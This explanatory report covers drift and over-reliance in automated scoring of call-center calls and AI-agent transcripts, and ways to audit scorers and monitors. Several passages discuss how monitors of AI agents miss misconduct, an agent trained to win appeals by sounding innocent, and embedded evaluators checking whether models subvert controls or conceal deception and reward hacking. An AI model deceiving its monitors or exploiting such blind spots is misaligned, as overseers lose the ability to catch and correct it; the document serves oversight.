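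*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) explains that the remedy for a change in the judge model depends on how its scoring has changed. If the new version scores everything higher or lower but ranks cases in the same order, the company can correct for the shift. If it ranks cases differently, no adjustment to the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the company has to rescore its old cases. A version that no longer distinguishes good cases from bad ones is unusable for that task. After one update to a Mistral model, 93% of research proposals got the same score. The model still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone who read only a few comments would not have noticed the problem.

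Some updates make little difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable change in accuracy between neighboring releases of MiniMax's models. But most of its tests had the models pick the better of two answers, which can't reveal a change in strictness. None of these four studies used call-center conversations, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that a call-center scorer built on such models can shift in the same way.

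### Evaluators who change their standard

Human labels can drift too. In the 2024 paper *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a language model's output and described a problem they called "criteria drift". Some practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some also reinterpreted existing ones. Two people at first failed any list of names that included a word that wasn't a proper noun, then decided that only most of the words had to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

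*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) later measured how much such judgments move. In the study, 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their overall ratings were only moderately reliable, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. The researchers also rated ideas from an AI system before and after it was tuned to their first ratings. The system seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for the change in how the researchers scored the idea they had rated twice.

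It is harder to establish that scores steadily become more lenient. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) found no overall inflation during a 90-day test on an online labor market, but busy clients' ratings may have risen by a full point by their 100th rating. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites research showing that average ratings on the freelancing site oDesk rose by one star in seven years, though better work could explain part of the increase. When call-center evaluators rescored Dutch medical calls after four weeks, they matched their own earlier scores only 55% of the time, which shows that they were inconsistent but not that they had become stricter or more lenient.

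### Old transcripts and fresh ones

To find the cause of a drift, the shop needs two sets of transcripts with human labels. The first is a fixed set of old transcripts, which the scorer rescores after every change to its model, prompt or settings. The second is a fresh random sample each month, which people label without seeing the scores.

The old transcripts and their labels stay the same, so if the scorer's results on them change by more than the small differences between repeated runs, the scorer has probably changed. If agreement with human labels falls only on the fresh sample, either the conversations or the evaluators' standard has changed. Today's evaluators can relabel some of the old transcripts, without seeing the original labels, to distinguish between these two causes.

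| Scorer's results on old transcripts | Agreement on fresh transcripts | New human labels for old transcripts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Fell | Same as before | The scorer |
| Unchanged | Fell | Different | The evaluators or the rules |
| Unchanged | Fell | Same as before | New topics or changed behavior |

In the last case, the shop can break down the fresh sample by topic. If agreement fell only on air-fryer calls, the new product is the likely cause. If it also fell on kettle refunds, the workers or customers have probably started to talk differently. More than one cause can apply at once, so the table is only a starting point.

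When the shop deliberately changes its rules, it has to relabel the affected answers in the fixed set. Otherwise a scorer that correctly applies the new 60-day refund limit will seem to have become less accurate. Where possible, the same people should do the labeling each month. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that for some measures the human standard depends on who does the labeling, so a change of labelers can look like drift.

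The fixed set has to be large enough to detect a version change. Twenty essays were usually enough for four of the five changes that Sunkavalli studied, but the smallest change needed about 100. Yes/no answers carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so a call center will probably need several hundred calls. Most should be ordinary calls, because Zhang and Yang found that one new model seemed much stricter on a specially built test set but only slightly stricter, if at all, on a broader pool.

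A set of fixed answers that is too small can also lead a company to blame the chatbot for a change in the judge. Li simulated a stream of chatbot answers in which only the judge had become harsher. With 50 fixed answers, and one rescored for every 20 positions in the stream, the method attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 fixed answers, and one rescored for every five positions, it never made that mistake. On a second dataset, the larger set reduced the number of mistakes from 58 to five. Li's rule is to suspect the judge first if both alarms go off close together, because a changed judge makes the alarm about the chatbot unreliable.

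### A fall from 88% to 83%

Suppose the scorer agreed with the human labels on 352 of 400 answers (88%) in May's fresh sample and on 332 of 400 (83%) in June's. The standard error of the difference is:

*√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 400 + 0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points*

The fall is therefore about two standard errors. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur in slightly under 5% of comparisons. The real fall could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points.

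This calculation treats the 400 answers as independent. If they come from 40 calls with ten questions each, and the errors within a call have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises to about 3.4 points. The same fall is then only 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a change.

The shop should rescore the fixed set immediately, because that takes almost no work. A five-point fall on that set would be much stronger evidence, since both results come from the same answers. If the scorer went from right to wrong on 24 answers and from wrong to right on four, the fall would be nearly four standard errors. If the results on the fixed set don't change, the shop should label another 400 fresh answers before altering the scorer. In the meantime, it can stop using the scores to set pay.

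Rewriting the judge's prompt right away is risky. Kleinkop and colleagues found that repeated prompt revisions can restore a judge's agreement with people after drift, but they warn that a revision that corrects known mistakes can cause new ones in cases the judge used to get right. The fixed set is a good test for that too.

Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. A call center that tests ten scorecard questions separately each month should expect about six false alarms a year. Testing after every new observation is worse. In Li's simulations of streams in which nothing had changed, a standard test used that way raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from the other.

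A threshold of three standard errors would reduce the yearly risk of a false alarm from a single monthly check to about 3%. But with samples of 400, it would miss a real five-point fall about five times out of six. It makes more sense to treat a fall of two standard errors as a reason to collect more labels, and to change the scorer only if the next sample confirms the fall.

For continuous monitoring, Li uses a method that works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make no profit on average, so a large profit is unlikely however often someone checks. It raised a false alarm in about 3% of the unchanged streams.

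### When the AI agent and its monitor change together

A call center's staff rarely changes overnight, but a company can replace every copy of an AI agent in an afternoon. It may update the monitor in the same week, especially if both run on models from the same developer. The shop can separate the two effects by having both monitors score chats from both agents. In this invented example, each figure is the pass rate on 10,000 comparable chats:

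| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old AI agent | 80% | 88% |
| New AI agent | 79% | 86% |

A dashboard would show the pass rate rising from 80% to 86%, but the whole increase comes from the new monitor. Each monitor passes the new agent slightly less often than the old agent. The comparison doesn't show which monitor is right, and both could be penalizing some harmless feature of the new agent's writing. The shop still needs human labels and a check of the payment system.

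The shop also has to make this comparison while the old monitor is still available. A provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study, before the model had scored any of the English essays.

A fixed test set can also leak into training. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of papers whose decisions were already public, and in all 27 cases where it named a first author, the name was right. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers it said it recognized, where Guo expected about five. A test on such papers may partly measure memory. Private customer chats are less likely to enter a model's general training data, but engineers may tune the monitor's prompt on them, or a vendor may use them to train the next version of its model. One warning sign is agreement that climbs to 95% on the fixed set but stays at 83% on fresh chats.

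The shop should therefore keep the fixed set away from anyone who tunes the monitor, and use separate examples for tuning. It can also replace a quarter of the set every three months. Each time, the current monitor should score both the outgoing and the incoming transcripts, so the shop doesn't mistake a harder batch for a worse monitor. Li also recommends refreshing the set periodically in case the human standard has changed.

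### Version records, overlap periods and dated scorecards

All of this depends on knowing what changed and when. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends recording the provider, model name, version, date and technical settings, and rerunning a fixed set of items whenever any of them changes. If reliability falls substantially, the user should pause or return to the earlier version. A call center should also record the prompt, the scorecard, the thresholds and the version of the speech-to-text model. For an AI agent, it should also record the agent's version and the tools it could use. Such a record is impossible if a vendor updates its scorer without notice, so the contract should require advance warning.

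Before switching scorers, the company should run both on the same transcripts for a few weeks and have people label a sample, especially cases where the two disagree. This overlap shows how far the average moves and which workers gain or lose. In Sunkavalli's study, correcting each version with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, usually to within about 13 points. But the correction didn't make individual scores reliable. After correction, one of the strictest models still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark. The company can use such a correction to join the parts of a chart from before and after the switch, but it shouldn't use one to convert a worker's old scores when deciding a bonus.

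Each score should include the date and version of its scorecard and scorer. A chart should have a visible break wherever either changed, unless the company has rescored the older transcripts. If it rescores them, it should keep the original results too. A worker who followed the 30-day refund rule in March shouldn't lose points because the software later rescored the call under June's rule.

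## Supervisors who rely on the score, and ways to challenge it

Suppose the kettle call scores 62 because the scorer missed the worker's apology, and a supervisor has to decide whether that score goes into a performance review. The supervisor is supposed to catch such mistakes, but accepting the score is easier because it takes one click, while listening to the call takes six minutes. Overruling the score may also require a written reason. If the supervisor is wrong to overrule it, the mistake is the supervisor's own, whereas a wrong score that the supervisor accepted looks like the software's mistake. A supervisor who does listen has already seen the 62 on the dashboard, and so probably listens for whatever explains it.

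Over-reliance means accepting software's output without checking it well enough to notice errors. The claim that these pressures cause it in call centers is an inference from how the work is organized. Figures on how often supervisors overrule automated scores are hard to find. The evidence from call centers is mostly interviews, and the experiments on over-reliance come from other fields.

### Supervisors who disagree with the score

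*AI in the Workplace Is Already Here. The First Battleground?* (Bannon, 2023) draws on interviews with call-center workers at several American companies. Lise Hildebrand Stern kept getting low automated sentiment scores at the cable company Spectrum. Her supervisor listened to the calls and told her she seemed to be doing a really good job, but the scores kept falling, and she quit after nine months. A former Comcast worker, who has a Filipino accent, had ranked in the company's top 100 for four years in a row. After Comcast introduced AI scoring, her scores fell below the required level, although her supervisor said she was using the right words.

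Both supervisors listened and disagreed with the low scores, so neither seems to have trusted the software too much. Yet the scores apparently still counted. A company can have attentive reviewers and still act on wrong scores if a reviewer's disagreement doesn't change the record.

Supervisors also find it hard to overrule a score when they don't know what it measures. A Comcast worker told Bannon her supervisor had said the system measured tone and pitch. A company spokesman said Comcast had turned that function off because it didn't make the scores more accurate. If he was right, the supervisor was coaching her on something that no longer affected her score. Hildebrand Stern never found out which keywords she was missing.

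The companies dispute parts of this account. Spectrum's parent company said the sentiment score is only one part of its reviews and that employees also get human input. Workers said they generally couldn't challenge the scores, while Comcast said they can do so at any time. Both could be true if Comcast permits challenges but they rarely succeed. Comcast gave no figures on how many scores it had changed.

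### Experiments on hiring and diagnosis

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with recommendations from a simulated AI model. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no model or an unbiased one. When the model favored one race, participants also favored that race in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations they thought were poor, so doubting the software isn't enough to protect against its bias.

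Doctors do better, but wrong advice can mislead them too. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received correct advice scored 85% on average, and those who received wrong advice on half of the cases scored 73%.

Both experiments used short tasks outside the daily routine of a call center. A supervisor who knows the worker may be more willing than a stranger to question a wrong score, but having 30 more scores to approve that morning may make a supervisor less willing. The experiments suggest that over-reliance is likely in call centers, but they don't show how common it is.

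### Agreeing with 97% of the scores

A company can detect some over-reliance with two numbers it may already have. Suppose a scorer gets 13% of yes/no answers wrong, about the rate of the best models on Dialpad's calls, and the reviewer agrees with 97% of its answers. The reviewer has then overruled only 3%. Even if every one of those was a real error, the other errors went through:

*errors endorsed ≥ scorer's error rate − share of answers overruled*

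That gives 13% − 3%, so the reviewer has endorsed errors in at least 10% of all cases. The true figure depends on which answers the reviewer overruled. For 1,000 answers, of which 130 are wrong:

| The 30 answers overruled | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Picked at random | 4 | 26 | 152 |
| All correct | 0 | 30 | 160 |

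Without review, 130 answers would be wrong, so overruling answers carelessly is worse than not reviewing them. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong.

The scorer's error rate has to come from the same kind of cases that the reviewer sees. If the reviewer sees only the scorer's least certain answers, half of them may be wrong, and a reviewer who agrees with 97% of the answers would be accepting errors in at least 47% of them. An agreement rate of 87% wouldn't prove that the reviewer is careful either, because the 13% of answers the reviewer overruled could have been correct.

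People who review AI agents' transcripts are more likely to have the opposite habit, dismissing flags. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, only 800 of the 10,790 flags were real problems, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 93% of the time. But a reviewer who confirms only 1% of the flags, or 108, has dismissed at least 692 of the 800 real problems. Anthropic's reviewers made this kind of mistake with some of the flagged training environments.

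Experiments on visual search suggest that rarity itself makes people miss things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in simulated luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a log is a different task, but a reviewer who has closed 50 false alarms in a row will probably read the next flag less carefully.

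### Coaching and discipline

A wrong score does less harm if the worker can ignore it. Partnership on AI found that some employers of call-center workers in India treated the advice that software gave during calls as suggestions, while others expected workers to follow it except perhaps in extreme circumstances. Workers in both groups remembered cases where the software was wrong, but those who were free to use their own judgment felt they had more control over the quality of their service. When the software is used for coaching, the worker, who was present for the call, acts as another reviewer.

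Doellgast and O'Brady (2020), in *Making call center jobs better*, surveyed about 2,100 American call-center workers in late 2017, all members of the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Around 70% felt that their employers used monitoring information mainly to discipline them, and around 30% agreed that it helped develop their skills. Stress was highest among workers who reported heavy electronic monitoring, frequent discipline and unreasonable targets.

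Discipline may not be the whole cause. The company with the most stressed workers also gave poorer training, and its workers feared layoffs more. The union emailed the survey to its members, and the answers covered only about 5% of the workforce, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. Still, 68% of respondents said their supervisor treated them with respect, so they weren't hostile to their managers in general. Dencik and colleagues found that workers in the UK and Greece traced their concerns about new technology to managers, company culture and business models. On that view, changing how managers use the scores would help more than making the scorer more accurate.

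The union ran a newer survey of nearly 3,000 call-center members in 2023 with researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities. According to Salaam, most respondents said automated feedback tools worsened their stress. Similar shares said the tools didn't make work fairer, easier or more interesting, or improve customer service. But tools that helped with training or finding product information were associated with higher job satisfaction. Respondents who simply disliked new technology would probably not have made that distinction.

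The survey measures opinions, so it can't show whether customers got better service or whether the scores were wrong. All the respondents were union members, and non-union workers have fewer protections. Salaam's summary was also part of the union's case for new laws. The results are decent evidence that many workers find automated feedback stressful, but weak evidence of how much of their stress it causes.

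### The case for automated feedback

Employers have good reasons to want these scores. Comcast scores most conversations and says that feedback on every call makes the scores more accurate and precise. Scoring more calls does reduce the effect of luck, but not of bias. Chasity Miller, who had worked for Comcast for more than seven years, told Bannon that the automated scores were more scientific than a manager's grades for one or two calls a week. Human evaluators can also be inconsistent, as they were on the Dutch medical phone lines, and a supervisor may have favorites.

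The best evidence that automated feedback can improve work comes from an experiment at an Asian financial technology company. In *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) varied whether an AI system or a manager wrote employees' feedback, and separately varied which of the two employees were told had written it. Employees performed about 13% better with feedback written by the AI system than with feedback written by managers. But those who were told their feedback came from AI performed about 5% worse than those who were told it came from a manager. This drop was smaller among employees who had been at the company longer.

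So the feedback was useful, but people partly discounted it. Hiding its source would be a poor solution, because workers can't object to a scorer they don't know exists. The experiment compared sources of advice and didn't test what happens when the same scores lead to discipline, so it supports using a scorer to coach workers but provides little evidence about using one to dismiss them.

### Disciplined for following the prompt

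Some workers told the CWA that they face discipline for following the software's prompts. Salaam doesn't say how many cases there were or how they ended, so it is unclear how often this happens. The complaint is plausible, because the software may not have the same rules or information as the people who judge the workers.

Johnathan Bragg sold home-repair plans for the insurer HomeServe. A prompt from the company's software wrongly indicated that a caller wanted to enroll in a plan. The man had a burst pipe and was waiting for a repair, and he became furious when Bragg repeated the prompt. Bannon doesn't report that Bragg was disciplined, but a scorer that read only the transcript could have marked him down for poor listening.

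Recording the prompts would settle many such cases. Suppose the appliance shop's software prompts a worker to promise a refund in three days, while the scorecard requires "five working days". If the transcript includes the prompt, the reviewer can see that the worker followed instructions. The shop should not deduct points for that, and it should correct the prompt for everyone. Before using any new prompt, the shop could have the scorer judge a call in which the worker follows it exactly. A failing score would reveal a contradiction between the prompt and the scorecard before any worker lost points for it.

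### Sixty mistakes in a year

Full coverage also makes it easier to build a case against a particular worker. In *Angry callers, complex calls*, Isaacs (2026) interviewed Sean O'Brady, a researcher at McMaster, who says managers can now search transcripts for every error by someone they want to dismiss, such as a worker who complained about conditions or took a lot of leave. Arbitrators, who settle disputes between unions and employers, often don't see such evidence as targeted.

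The worker in the first section, who takes 50 calls a day and makes a serious mistake in one out of 200, makes 60 such mistakes in 48 weeks. A supervisor who reviews two calls a week finds about one serious mistake every two years, but a search of all the transcripts could find most of the 60. A list of 50 serious mistakes looks damning even if every colleague has a similar list.

An arbitrator should therefore ask for a comparison. The company could run the same search on the calls of ten randomly chosen colleagues and have someone judge all the results without seeing the names. If the colleagues average 58 mistakes, the worker's 60 are no reason for dismissal. The company should also explain why it searched this worker's calls. This safeguard is an inference from the arithmetic, and it won't help a worker who has no right to a hearing.

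### Appeals and contracts

An appeal protects the worker and can also alert the company to a possible fault in its scorer. HomeServe's British phone software kept failing to send callers to the water-line department because it mistook "leak" for "lake". The problem was easy to fix once a data scientist noticed it. A scorer could make the same mistake, and the workers who lose points for it are likely to notice first.

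For an appeal to work, the worker has to see the answer to each scoring question and the passage of the call it came from, because a score of 62 alone gives them nothing specific to dispute. Someone who hasn't seen the score should then judge the call and have the power to change the record. If the appeal succeeds, the call center should check other workers' scores for the same error. Otherwise, only workers with the time and confidence to appeal will have their scores corrected.

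Appeals still correct only the scores that are too harsh. Miller was unusual in saying that her high scores didn't make her a better performer. Suppose a scorer gets 130 of 1,000 answers wrong, half of them too harsh and half too lenient. Workers successfully appeal 32 of the 65 harsh scores and none of the lenient ones. The individual scores are fairer, but the overall pass rate, which used to be right because the errors canceled out, is about three percentage points too high. A company needs random checks to find the lenient errors, and it shouldn't treat the number of appeals as the scorer's error rate.

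Union contracts can give workers some of these rights. In the survey that Equitable Growth published in March 2026, 38% of the 1,634 union members said their contract had provisions on automated management or surveillance, usually just one or two, and another 42% didn't know whether theirs had any. Notice of new tools was the most common provision, at 23%, and only 12% reported a right to correct the data.

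The survey covered all sectors and recorded what members believed in early 2025, so it doesn't show how many call-center contracts include an appeal. Workers are unlikely to get many errors corrected through a right they don't know they have. Workers who reported a right to correct data tended to feel they had more influence over technology at work, but the survey found no such link for a right to dispute decisions. Perhaps a dispute comes too late to feel like influence, though the survey can't establish the reason.

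Contracts can also restrict the monitoring itself, as the CWA's do. One union agreement forbids using keyword searches to track calls, according to Isaacs. In cases O'Brady's team studied in Germany and Italy, employers could monitor teams but not individuals. Team scores protect workers from targeted searches and can still show that a new refund rule confuses everybody. But they can't identify a worker who keeps skipping the identity check, so the call center would need another way to investigate a customer's complaint about fraud.

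### Who objects for an AI agent

A reviewer can ask an AI agent to explain a flagged action, and its answer may point to evidence that the monitor overlooked. But the agent has no stake of its own in an accurate verdict and no right to appeal. If its developer trained it to win appeals, it might just become better at sounding innocent. People therefore have to find the monitor's errors, and they usually notice only the ones that inconvenience them.

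| Error | Who may notice with a worker | Who may notice with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm that blocks or punishes | The worker | The user whose task stops |
| False alarm that is only recorded | The worker, if the score is visible | Probably nobody |
| Miss that harms a customer | The customer, or the colleague who takes the next call | The customer |
| Miss that harms an outsider or stays hidden | Perhaps a colleague | Perhaps the outsider, often nobody |

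Engineers who use coding agents will complain if a monitor keeps blocking legitimate work, but nobody at a company has the same motive to report a monitor that flags too little. The people with the most to lose when a monitor misses something may be outside the company and unaware of the miss. The Philadelphia police, for example, didn't notice the false murder tip until Anthropic told them.

A company could appoint someone to challenge the monitor's results, as a worker would. One person or model would argue that the AI agent did nothing wrong in each sampled flagged case, and another would look for misconduct in each sampled transcript without a flag. Their pay or reward should depend on errors that a third party confirms, because rewarding the number of objections would produce bad ones. This proposal draws on an analogy with union representatives, and evidence that it works for transcript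 monitors is hard to find.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, both companies have let outside evaluators work inside them. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from the nonprofit METR. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

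Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but that the company can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything itself because some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

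METR's first reports under redaction terms like these show how useful such rights are. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it. Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't check METR's reasoning.

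On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but disagreed about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. An employee might have reached the same view but probably could not have published it. Both reports show that an embedded evaluator can contradict a company in public, but because they concern how much AI speeds up AI research, they don't show that an evaluator can find what a monitor misses.

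OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. Apollo will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable, which is close to asking what a monitor would miss. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

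Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilots' limited scopes fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. This matters because a company that sets the scope can leave out, perhaps by accident, the part of its monitoring that works worst. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

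Access alone doesn't correct errors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Hildebrand Stern's supervisor had all the access needed to judge her calls, but the score was not changed.

### Judging before seeing the score

The most direct remedy for over-reliance is to have reviewers record their own verdict before the software shows its score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar measures on 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's help. The measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but they didn't eliminate it, and participants liked them less than the easier designs. Supervisors whose bonuses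 depend on speed may well try to get around them.

Recording both verdicts also lets the call center measure how strongly the score influences reviewers. Suppose reviewers judge 200 calls and at first disagree with the scorer on 30. After seeing the scores, they switch to the scorer's answer on 20 of those. Another person then judges the 20 without seeing the scores. If the scorer was right on 15, seeing the scores helped. If it was right on only five, the reviewers gave up 15 correct answers after seeing the scores.

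A blind review isn't fully blind if reviewers receive only flagged calls, because they know the software found a possible problem in each one. The call center should mix in unflagged calls and hide past scores. Each blind review requires listening to the whole call, so the call center will probably have to reserve these reviews for appeals, disciplinary cases and a random sample.

### Planted cases and time limits

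Planted cases measure how often reviewers who see the score catch wrong ones. The call center takes old calls whose correct answers are undisputed, attaches wrong scores to some, and puts all of the calls in the reviewers' ordinary queue. If reviewers overrule 24 of 40 wrong scores, they catch an estimated 60% of errors, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. After six months and 240 wrong scores, the margin falls to about six points.

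A reviewer who overrules everything would catch all 40 wrong scores, so the queue also needs planted cases with correct scores. The wrong scores should be as subtle as real errors. If they are all absurd, such as a perfect score for a worker who swears at the customer, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and the shop will overestimate how well they catch real errors. The shop should tell reviewers that the queue contains planted cases, keep the false scores out of workers' records, and avoid ranking reviewers on a single month's results.

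For AI agents, the planted cases should include real misconduct that reviewers are likely to dismiss. Adding five known problems to the 50 or so flagged transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week would give 100 test cases in 20 weeks. The company should also plant some problems before the automated second stage, which discards far more flags than people do.

Planting problems may also keep reviewers more alert, since people in the luggage experiments missed fewer targets when targets were common. But one extra problem in 1,000 flags would hardly change how rare problems seem. Short practice sessions with many problems and immediate feedback are more promising, and they worked in later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues.

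A workload limit is easier to set for calls than for logs. A reviewer can listen to at most 80 six-minute calls in an eight-hour day, so someone who approves 200 can't have heard them all in full at normal speed. An AI agent's log has no fixed length, but the review software can record whether the reviewer opened the tool results before closing the flag. Time spent is a weak measure, because a reviewer can leave a log open without reading it. A company can choose a limit by comparing the share of planted errors reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift. If they catch 70% at the start and 45% at the end, they have too many cases or too few breaks.

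An outside auditor can then check whether the company is testing its system honestly. The auditor should draw the sample and include confirmed flags, dismissed flags and transcripts the monitor never flagged. In a call center, the union could name the auditor, and workers could remove customers' personal details before the files leave the company. At an AI company, the auditor and the company could agree in advance on a few numbers that the company may not redact, such as how many cases the auditor checked and how many verdicts it would have changed. Those numbers would reveal little to a competitor but would let outsiders see whether the reviewers are correcting the software or only approving its verdicts.
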